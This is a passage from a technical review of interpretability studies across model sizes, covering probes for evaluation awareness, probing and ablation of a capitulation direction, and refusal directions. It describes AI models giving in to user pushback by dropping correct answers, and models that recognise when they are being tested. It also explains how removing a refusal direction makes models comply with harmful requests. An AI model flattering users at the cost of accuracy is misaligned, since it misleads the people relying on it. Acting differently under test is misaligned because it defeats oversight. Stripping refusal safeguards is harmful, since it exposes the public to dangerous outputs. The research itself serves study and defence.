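| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.696 at 0.98 | 0.665 at 0.04 |

The tuned models' scores no longer rise with size, and the 1B now scores higher than the 4B. For both larger sizes, the best layer also moves, from the last few layers to the first few in the base model and from the middle to the end in the tuned model. Both columns use the same directions, so only the test prompts differ.

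Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the internal representation survives changes of format. Their logistic regression probe on Gemma 2 9B still scored at least 0.98 after they altered the SAD prompts, while the model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. The alterations in this test mostly added text around a prompt, such as a notice that the assistant is being tested. The probe could still rely on the original wording, so the result shows that it tolerates extra text but does not establish what it detects. The mean-difference probe, which was not trained on SAD prompts, stayed near chance.

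Nayan and colleagues tried to use a sparse dictionary to find out what the probe picks up in the tuned Gemma 3 1B. No single latent closely matched the probe's direction; the highest cosine similarity was 0.198. Most of the latents that differed between evaluation and deployment prompts corresponded to digits, capital letters or other formatting. One latent, linked to words for "statement" in several languages, had an average activation of 12.3 on benchmark questions and less than 2 on the other kinds of prompt, including rewritten user requests. Another was more active on evaluation prompts overall, but it was most active on conversational text, whether or not the text came from a test. They did not repeat the analysis on the 4B, although Google DeepMind has published dictionaries for the larger Gemma 3 models, so no one has yet used sparse dictionaries to compare evaluation awareness across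 model sizes.

### Other parts of situational awareness

The closest thing to a size series for another level is about a model's knowledge of its own mistakes. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports probes that predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning will end in a wrong answer. The AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.669 at 7B, 0.762 at 14B and 0.977 at 72B. The paper attributes the dip to how the models were trained. It could also come from differences in the examples, since each model makes its own mistakes, and a stronger model's are probably rarer and harder to spot. As with the deception probes, using the same texts for every model would remove this difference, but the probes would then measure whether a model can spot errors in general instead of its own.

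There seem to be no comparable probe studies across model sizes for the remaining levels, such as whether a model represents that it is an AI or how its developers trained it. Better probes alone would not fill this gap, because it is also unclear what the test questions measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted and notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam. Higher scores from larger models on such questions could therefore reflect better general knowledge.

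## Giving in to user pushback: probing and ablation in eight models

Most of the probes described so far detect a property of the text, such as whether a statement is false. Researchers can also use probes to try to predict what a model is about to do. One such behaviour is capitulation, in which a model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong answer. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicts capitulation in five Qwen2.5 and three Llama models, and concluded that a usable one emerges somewhere between 3B and 7B or 8B parameters. They then removed the direction from three models to see whether behaviour changed.

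### The task

Each conversation starts with one of the 568 trivia questions. After the model's first answer, the user makes one of four kinds of objection:

- simple doubt, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- authoritative, where an expert or a source contradicts the answer
- emotional, where the user is upset or disappointed
- social, where other people disagree with the answer

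Each kind has five wordings. A fixed rule picks one wording for each question and kind, so all the models get the same objection to the same question. Each question therefore produces four conversations.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers. A model that was right at first can keep its answer, switch to a wrong one, or abandon its answer without giving another, while a model that was wrong at first can recover. One of the researchers regraded 200 conversations without seeing Haiku's verdicts and agreed with 81% of them. All 200 came from the 1B Llama and the 1.5B Qwen, so this check provides little evidence about grading on the larger models.

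Aamir and Bin Adil registered six hypotheses, their pass marks and the order of the experiments before collecting any data. The registration named four models: Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 7B, and Llama at 1B and 8B. They added the other four later and treat those results as exploratory. The results from the registered Qwen models show only that the change occurs between 1.5B and 7B, and the narrower range of 3B to 7B depends on an exploratory result.

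### From conversations to a direction

The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the residual stream at every layer on the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer.
2. Keep the matched questions, which produced at least one flip and one hold. For each one, subtract the average activation on holds from the average on flips, then average these differences over all Q matched questions: v = (1/Q) Σ (h̄_flip − h̄_hold).
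3. Leave out one question, refit v on the rest, and score the conversations about the missing question. Repeat for every question and compute one AUROC from all the scores.
4. Shuffle the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times and rerun the procedure each time. The average AUROC plus two standard deviations is the shuffled-label threshold.
5. Pass the direction if its AUROC is at least 0.70 and also above the shuffled-label threshold.
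6. As a positive control, use the same procedure to separate conversations that contain an objection from ones that don't.

Leaving out whole questions matters because conversations about the same question share most of their text. In an earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) fitted a direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B using 52 conversations about 13 questions. Its AUROC was 0.81 on the data used to fit it, but 0.53 when they left out whole questions. The higher figure came from overfitting, since the model's activations have 1,536 dimensions, far more than the number of examples.

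The perfect scores on the positive control don't show that the procedure would find a faint direction, because an objection makes a prompt longer and changes its format, and these differences are very easy to detect.

| Model | Matched questions | Relative depth of best layer | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.13 | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail |
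| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.82 | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.92 | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.68 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.65 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.81 | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.54 | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.75 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass |

All three models with at least 7B parameters pass, and none of the smaller ones do. In Qwen, the AUROC is flat from 1.5B to 3B and then jumps. In Llama, it rises gradually, but the two smaller models were derived from the 8B model, so they are not independent evidence about size.

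### How firm the step is

Aamir and Bin Adil give no confidence intervals for these AUROCs. If each matched question contributes four independent conversations, and about 40% of them are flips, the standard error would be roughly 0.03 to 0.04 for most of the models and about 0.07 for the 0.5B model. Conversations about the same question are not independent, so the true standard errors are probably larger.

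By this estimate, the rise of 0.161 from Qwen2.5-3B to 7B is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 7B to 14B and the rise from Llama 3B to 8B are each only about 1.3 times their standard errors. Llama-3.1-8B passes the threshold by 0.010, about a third of its standard error, so it could easily have failed on a different set of questions. The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is consistent with either no signal or a clear pass.

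As in the evaluation-awareness studies, reporting each model's best layer adds some upward bias. The best of 28 layers with no signal could come close to the shuffled-label threshold by chance. This hardly matters for Qwen2.5-7B, which is far above its threshold, but it weakens the claim that the smaller models also contain a faint signal. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, is only 0.010 above its threshold.

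The small models' scores and best layers also changed between the two papers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.582 at layer 5 in the earlier paper and 0.632 at layer 23 in the later one, which used more questions and more varied wordings. Llama-3.2-1B went from 0.548 at layer 10 to 0.569 at layer 13. When the best layer moves from near the bottom of a model to near the top, it is probably the peak of a noisy curve.

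Models that rarely give in also provide few examples of giving in. Qwen2.5-14B flipped in only 15.1% of conversations, which left 123 flips to learn from. Aamir and Bin Adil say they can't tell whether its lower AUROC means that the direction is no more readable than at 7B or only that they estimated it from less data. As with the truth probes in the label-budget example, whether a probe passes a fixed threshold can depend partly on how many labels it had.

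### The kind of objection as a shortcut

A more serious weakness of the design is that each question gets only one conversation per kind of objection. As a result, in all 1,499 matched pairs, the flip and the hold on the same question followed different kinds of objection. If a model gives in more often to one kind, a probe can score well by recognising the kind of objection from the prompt.

Models do have such preferences. Qwen2.5-7B flipped only after simple doubt on 49 questions and only after the emotional objection on 15. A detector that merely ranked simple doubt above emotional appeals would put 49 of those 64 pairs in the right order, or 77%. The same calculation is possible for every model:

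| Model | Flipped only after simple doubt | Flipped only after emotional objection | Pairs a detector of the kind would rank correctly | AUROC of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11 | 11 | 50% | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37 | 15 | 71% | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 28 | 56% | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 15 | 77% | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 | 77% | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35 | 30 | 54% | 0.569 |
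| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 | 51 | 64% | 0.655 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 45 | 70% | 0.710 |

The last two columns have a rank correlation of 0.64, or 0.86 without the 0.5B model, which has only 17 matched questions. The counts cover only one of the six possible pairings of objections, so they don't show how much of the AUROC comes from this shortcut. But they suggest that the step may only reflect stronger preferences between kinds of objection in the larger models.

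The first layer provides more evidence of the shortcut. Aamir and Bin Adil also scored every attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of the heads in the first layer scored above their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the model. First-layer heads have only mixed the raw token vectors, so they can reflect the wording of the objection but not a decision about whether to give in.

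To check whether the main direction marked more than the kind of objection, the researchers fitted a separate direction within each of the four kinds. If the main direction only marked the kind, these four directions should have little in common. All 46 cosine similarities between them were positive, ranging from 0.10 to 0.74 in the three models that passed. But the four may be similar because they all separate hard questions from easy ones, since the researchers fitted them without matching questions. Their similarity to the main direction, between 0.28 and 0.81 across the models, is better evidence because matching removes difficulty from that direction. The main direction therefore probably contains more than the kind of objection. Running all five wordings of each kind on every question would allow a cleaner test, because some flips and holds would then share both the question and the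 kind.

### Removing the direction

Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer of three models. They measured the effect on questions not used to fit the direction, and counted only those that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate without ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
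|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the flip rate fell by about a quarter, to 13.0%. The rate of abandoned answers also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model kept its original answer more often and wasn't just avoiding the question.

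Aamir and Bin Adil conclude from these three results that probe quality predicts whether a direction affects behaviour, but statistical significance does not. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B beat its shuffled-label threshold, yet removing it had no detectable effect.

Three models are too few to support that conclusion. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction could matter as much as the 7B model's. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, which is about the standard error of the difference. The effects also don't follow the order of the AUROCs, since the middle model shows a slight rise. Even if there were no relationship, the model with the best of three probes would show the largest fall a third of the time.

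Llama-3.1-8B seems to differ from Qwen2.5-7B, but it comes from another family, and its output had technical problems during the ablation. The registration also required an ablation on Qwen2.5-14B, which would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers postponed it because of a spending limit. They predict it will have no effect. Removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B would also be a closer control than removing a weak direction from another model.

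There is a general reason why a readable direction need not affect behaviour. Let u be the direction, scaled to unit length, and let g be the gradient of the model's tendency to give in, which shows how sensitive that tendency is to each coordinate of the activation h. For a small change at one layer, ablation alters the tendency by approximately

−(u·h)(g·u).

A probe's AUROC depends only on u·h. If later layers ignore the direction, g·u is zero and ablation does nothing, however accurate the probe.

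Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of such a gap in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on similar conversations, based on questions about common misconceptions. In Gemma, a logistic regression on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its direction barely changed the share of correct answers that flipped, which was 40.7% without steering and 41.2% with it. Steering a few attention heads instead lowered that share to 34.4% in Gemma, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

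Gemma's improvement, a fall of 6.3 points, could be chance, because the published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, of which the model got about 86 right at first. The Llama result is much stronger, although steering heads in a random direction also lowered that model's rate, to 42.7%.

An accuracy of 99.6% also seems too high for a forecast of what the model will do. Genadi and colleagues print a pair of examples that are identical until the model's second answer, where one version apologises and the other stands firm. If the probe reads activations from that answer, it can detect the apology itself. Aamir and Bin Adil read the last token before the answer, which is a harder task. When they scored individual heads, Qwen2.5-7B had the most above a corrected threshold (12 of 784), and its residual stream also gave the best reading. The 0.5B and 1.5B Qwens and the 1B and 3B Llamas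 had none. They found no model where the heads carried a clear signal that the residual stream lacked, but the two studies' designs differ too much for this to settle the disagreement.

The way researchers build a direction also changes its effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three mean-difference directions for capitulation. The one built from replies with a short phrase of agreement or disagreement added was the most effective for steering and left the model's text the most coherent. So if a direction fails to change behaviour at one model size, a better-built version may still work.

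### Behaviour and readability change differently

The researchers had predicted that, at every model size, pushback would lead models to abandon correct answers more often than to correct wrong ones. They compared the flip rate among initially correct answers with the recovery rate among initially wrong ones.

| Model | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
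| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

The prediction was wrong. The ratio falls with each increase in model size in both families and reaches about 1 at 7B to 8B. Asking a small model whether it is sure does more harm than good, but by 7B it is roughly neutral.

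Most of this decline comes from better recovery. Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B flip about equally often, but the recovery rate rises from 3.6% in the smaller model to 19.4% in the larger one. A larger model encodes more facts, so it is more likely to produce the right answer on a second try. The falling ratio is therefore poor evidence that models become more resistant to pressure as they grow, and the flip rate has no steady trend below 7B.

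Aamir and Bin Adil point out that the ratio falls smoothly over the range where readability jumps, and infer that the two changes are separate. There was little reason to expect them to move together. The ratio depends on how often a model changes its answer, while the AUROC measures how well its activations distinguish the objections that succeed from those that fail. Those objections could be easy or hard to tell apart however often the model changes its answer.

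### Five measurement hazards

The results in both papers depend on many small choices about how to run and grade the models. Aamir and Bin Adil describe five that could have changed their conclusions.

Numerical precision is the most relevant factor for comparisons across sizes. Computers can store each of a model's numbers in 32 bits (float32) or in 16 bits (bfloat16 or float16), which halves the memory but rounds more coarsely. With the same model and prompts, the grader's verdicts matched the float32 run in 88.4% of conversations for bfloat16 and 89.6% for float16. All the runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring next token. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is picked and all the text after it.

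These changes may partly cancel out in an average flip rate. They matter more when precision varies with model size. A 14B model takes about 56 gigabytes in float32, so researchers are tempted to run small models in float32 and large ones in 16 bits. A difference between the formats would then look like an effect of size. Aamir and Bin Adil ran every model in float32, which is why their series stops at 14B.

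The second hazard is counting abandoned answers as flips. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the odds of flipping under the emotional objection are 0.41 times those under simple doubt. If abandoned answers are counted as flips, the ratio becomes 1.47, and the emotional objection appears more effective than simple doubt.

Wording causes the third. Some paraphrases left out the request to reconsider, and models often responded to the premise instead of the question. When told that their friends disagreed, for example, models replied that they had no friends. The original wordings led to abandonment in 0.9% of conversations, compared with 25% to 30% for three of the new ones. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments were replies of this kind.

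Varying the wording also overturned a result from the earlier paper. With one sentence per kind of objection, emotional appeals were far more effective than simple doubt on Llama-3.2-1B, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five wordings, the odds ratio was 0.86 and the difference was no longer detectable.

The fourth hazard is the software used for ablation, which must be able to alter activations while the model runs. Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations when run with this software, but in under 1% with the faster program used for the behavioural results. The loops were equally common with and without the ablation, so they don't bias the comparison, but they do mean that the model behaved differently in the ablation test than in the other experiments.

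A threshold of two standard deviations above the shuffled average works badly for attention heads, because their shuffled scores contain many extreme values. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, which was above the threshold corrected for searching all 784 heads (0.821) but below the head's own threshold (0.924). The model therefore failed the head test under the registered rule.

Grading can cause errors as large as any of these. In the earlier paper, grading replies by searching for the right answer lowered the measured capitulation rate by 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. The search missed replies such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which mention the correct answer, Mars, while abandoning it.

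### Other comparisons across sizes

Several other studies of sycophancy include models of different sizes, but none repeats this experiment on a clean ladder.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, compared five Qwen models on how strongly they favour "No" over "Yes" when a user states something false. They report that resistance grows roughly with the logarithm of model size, but the five models come from three generations:

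| Model | Separation between false and true premises |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.34 |

Separation differs by a factor of two between the two 4B models, and is almost as high in Qwen3-4B as in Qwen2.5-7B. It rises with size within Qwen3.5 and within Qwen2.5, but each trend has only two data points. Separation is also measured as a difference in raw output scores, whose scale can vary between models.

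Liu and colleagues also measured how much the last layer's MLP contributes to the preference for "No", relative to what the residual stream already contains. They attribute differences in this ratio mainly to the recipe used to train models as assistants. But the largest difference in their table is between two models of the same generation, Qwen2.5-7B (1.06) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.23).

Their ablations suggest that capitulation depends on fewer neurons in smaller models. Silencing 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B reduced capitulation from 36.7% of 30 questions to none, while silencing 50 in Qwen3-4B reduced it from 60% to 16.7%. The two models again differ in generation as well as size. In the 2B model, silencing the ten most important neurons also cut the rate at which it corrected users' false claims from 51.5% to zero. Those neurons seem to promote disagreement with earlier statements, including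 the model's own correct answers. Aamir and Bin Adil report flips and abandonments but not recoveries after ablating their direction in Qwen2.5-7B, so their ablation may have a similar side effect.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied a different situation, in which the user states a belief and asks whether it is correct. For each of 12 models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they respond to wrong and right user beliefs, and again by how differently they respond to false and true statements. The share of top heads common to both lists does not change consistently with model size within families. It was 0.87, 0.62 and 0.67 in Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B, and 0.58, 0.59 and 0.67 in Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 32B and 72B.

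Pandey does report a trend from 2B to 70B in another test, which decodes each layer's residual stream as if it were the last. The test measures the gap in how strongly the model favours the correct reply between cases where it resists pushback and cases where it gives in. In the smallest model, this gap peaked partway through the layers at 127% above its final value. The excess was 89% in the middle model and zero in the largest. Pandey concludes that small models work out the correct reply and then override it at a late stage, while the 70B model has no such separate stage. But the three models are Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, so each size is also a different family. Running the same test on the three Gemma 2 models already in the study would have separated the effect of size from that of family.

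The same study shows that behaviour can change greatly at a fixed size. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretrained base but newer assistant training, did so 3.5% of the time. Removing Pandey's "sycophancy direction" made models agree more often, raising the rate in Gemma-2-27B from 10.5% to 100%. That direction indicates that the user is wrong, and the model needs this information to disagree. Aamir and Bin Adil's direction indicates that the model is about to give in, so removing it should make the model agree less often.

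One result is evidence against the idea that capitulation becomes more readable with model size. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences that commit a reasoning model to a user's wrong suggestion. Probes distinguished these from sentences that commit it to the right answer with 73.8% accuracy in a 1.5B Qwen model and 76.1% in a 7B, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probe was more accurate in the smaller model (68.3% versus 63.2%). Duszenko doesn't mention keeping all the sentences from a conversation together in either the training or the test data. Without that precaution, a probe at the prompt could match test examples to conversations in its training data, an error that holding out whole questions prevents.

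Sycophancy may also be more than one concept. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions, where the model drops a neutral stance and adopts the user's view. They trained a probe on each kind of sycophancy and tested each probe on both kinds.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B AUROC |
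|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering directions for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, so the two models seem to organise sycophancy differently. The comparison includes only one model from each family, so it can't show whether size contributes to the difference. In a study across model sizes, a probe trained only on facts could show sycophancy appearing at one size while sycophancy about opinions changes with size in a different way.

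Their Llama result also shows how much the reading position matters. On factual capitulation in Llama-3.1-8B, Baez and colleagues reached 0.91 with activations from the end of the model's second answer. Aamir and Bin Adil reached 0.710 on the same model with activations from just before that answer began. The questions and probes differed too, but predicting capitulation from the prompt is harder than recognising it in a finished answer.

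## Refusal directions at different model sizes

Aamir and Bin Adil found a usable capitulation direction only in their larger models, but researchers have found refusal directions in chat models from 0.8B to 72B parameters. Whether refusal directions change as models grow is still an open question. Only four studies seem to have measured them at three or more sizes in one model family, and none seems to have tracked the refusal latents of sparse dictionaries in this way.

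### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on separate examples. Removing this direction, as Aamir and Bin Adil did with theirs, made the models comply with many harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

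Arditi and colleagues wanted to show that the finding was general. They did not analyse size, but their tables include four sizes of first-generation Qwen and three of Llama-2. The refusal score below is log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the reply starts with a token typical of refusals. A score of zero means that P is 0.5.

| Model | Relative depth of direction | Refusal score on harmful prompts, direction removed | Refusal score on harmless prompts, direction added | Points lost on TruthfulQA after removal |
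|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.63 | −4.4 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.53 | −5.4 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.58 | −5.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.78 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.44 | −5.3 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.65 | −4.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.26 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Neither the direction's depth nor the two refusal scores change steadily with size. The direction is deepest in the largest Qwen and shallowest in the largest Llama-2. In Llama-3, the refusal score with the direction added falls from 7.7 at 8B to 0.1 at 70B. This drop could result from the selection rule, which favoured candidate directions that worked well when removed and required only a positive score when added.

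The results for the models' behaviour are also mixed. After the refusal direction was removed, Llama-2 answered 22.6% of 159 harmful requests at 7B, 6.9% at 13B and 4.4% at 70B. Those figures are with the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without it, the figures were 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9%, so the system prompt mattered more than size. Qwen answered between 74.8% and 84.3% at 7B, 14B and 72B, with or without the prompt, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

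Only TruthfulQA, a quiz on common misconceptions, shows a consistent trend. In all five families, the larger the model, the less its score dropped when the refusal direction was removed. If size made no difference, the chance of seeing this order in every family would be about 1 in 1,150.

However, the trend did not hold in newer models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5 and found a loss of 3.6 points at 1.5B, 3.0 at 3B, 4.4 at 7B and 7.5 at 14B. They also found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. Removing those directions caused a loss of between 2.5 and 3.1 points at every size, so the way researchers fit the direction can create or hide a trend.

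### Doses in each model's own units

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, added refusal directions to Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. They measured how far this shifted the models' choices between a refusing and a complying answer. The largest shift at any layer fell with size, and they summarised it as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x),

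where x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all the decline comes between the two smaller models. It also has three constants for three data points, so a close fit is no evidence for an exponential law.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the added vector with more computation in later layers. Differences in steering strength could also explain the decline. They scaled each vector to the average length of their difference vectors rather than to the length of the model's activations, so the vector's size relative to the activations may have differed across the three models.

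Relative strength matters because each layer rescales its input to a roughly standard length before processing it. Adding a perpendicular vector 12% as long as the activation turns the activation by about 7 degrees, while adding one 27% as long turns it by about 15. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found ratios of vector length to activation length from 12% to 27% in five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, using directions for concepts such as Paris. The ratio did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

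When they added the raw vectors at a fixed relative depth, steering seemed to grow stronger with every increase in size. Wu and colleagues then set the length of each push to a fraction c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖u,

where u is the unit vector along the direction. They chose the layer and c on some concepts and measured the effect on others. Steering now worked at every size, with a slope of +0.31 per doubling (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). That is no clear trend, though the interval allows for a moderate rise. Correcting the units, the outcome measure or the choice of layer and strength was enough on its own to remove the apparent trend.

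Refusal directions differ in length even more. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports lengths from 0.90 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 42.6 in Qwen3.5-27B. A vector of length 1 would therefore be longer than the smallest model's whole average shift but only 2% as long as the largest model's. Models of similar size can differ just as much. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), directions of unit length needed a strength of 100 for Gemma 2 9B, 15 for Qwen-7B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B to have broadly similar effects.

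The dose can be measured in at least two reasonable units: a fraction of the activation's length, or a multiple of the model's own mean difference. In the second unit, a dose of 1 moves the activations as far as the harmful examples do on average. In the Qwen3 models, one mean difference ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, so a trend that appears in only one unit may be due to the choice of unit.

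Other steering studies also disagree about whether steering works better in larger models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that 5 of 23 concepts were steerable in Pythia at 160M and 9 of 23 at 6.9B. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports significantly better results on OLMo-7B than on OLMo-32B in 8 of 16 set-ups, and worse ones in 2.

### Five sizes of Qwen3.5

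Zhang and colleagues provide the best size comparison of refusal so far, although they were studying how much refusal depends on single words. They used eight models, including five sizes of Qwen3.5. To fit a direction, they appended either an alarming word, such as "bomb", or a neutral one, such as "garden", to the same prompt. They then averaged the difference in activations just before the reply over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, at the same relative depth in every model.

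They then tested the direction on other prompts and words. Adding an alarming word to the end of a prompt made all eight models refuse more often. Pushing the activations back along the direction removed some of this extra refusal, and pushing them forwards on the original prompts caused refusals. Each push was 1.5 times the model's own mean shift. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The first column comes from 130 prompts and the others from 136, and the two sets share only 64 prompts.

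| Model | Added by an alarming word | Removed by pushing back | Created by pushing forwards | Removal beyond a random direction of equal length | Removal beyond a random direction of equal disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 38 | 28 | 39 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37 | 27 | 34 | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 11 |

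The 0.8B model differs from the others mainly because the alarming words added so little refusal that there was little to remove. Its direction removed 92% of the added refusal, among the highest shares of the eight models. From 2B upwards, the amount of refusal removed hardly changes, while the amount created falls from 39 points to 28. Larger models may therefore be harder to push into refusing, which would fit the Llama-2 result, but this evidence comes from only one model family and one unit of dose.

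The last two columns compare the refusal direction with random ones, because any large enough push can disturb a model and change its answers. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. This is a weak control, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions usually has little effect.

For a harder control, Zhang and colleagues strengthened a random direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts as much as the refusal direction did. They measured the change by KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities before and after the intervention. The random direction had to be made 1.7 to 4.7 times as strong to match. Against this control, the refusal direction's advantage was 27 to 30 points in the 2B and 4B models but only 11 in the 9B and 27B models. About half the effect in the two largest models could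 therefore come from disturbing the model in general. But they used only one such random direction per model, so the smaller advantage in the larger models could be due to chance.

### Several directions with similar effects

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because the model lacks the ability to fulfill it, or because it leaves out necessary information. Joad and colleagues computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7B to 9B parameters. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

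The directions had almost the same effect when applied strongly. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how they made models refuse. For example, one made models stress that they are not human, and another made them say that they didn't understand. Joad and colleagues report that the directions also shared the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals at weaker strengths. This is more informative, because similar rates are unsurprising when nearly every prompt leads to a refusal. Directions built from randomly chosen SAE latents had much weaker effects.

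The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. Removing a direction fitted on safety refusals largely stopped those refusals, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in several categories unrelated to safety. In the sparse dictionaries for Gemma and Llama, the categories share a core of refusal latents and each also has more specialised ones, which may explain the remaining refusals. This analysis covers one size per family, but it implies that a comparison across sizes should use the same mix of refusals at each size, because a different mix would change the direction.

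Wollschläger and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B parameters. They searched for sets of perpendicular directions that control refusal when mixed in any positive proportions. As they added directions, the effect weakened faster in the smaller models, so larger models appear to support more refusal directions. They suggest this is because larger models have a wider residual stream. That could also explain the similar result for truth directions.

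Perpendicular refusal directions need not be separate mechanisms, since removing one can weaken another in later layers. A stricter test counts two directions as separate only if removing either one leaves the measured strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test, and counting those that pass at each model size would be a better basis for comparison.

### Refusing at the right time

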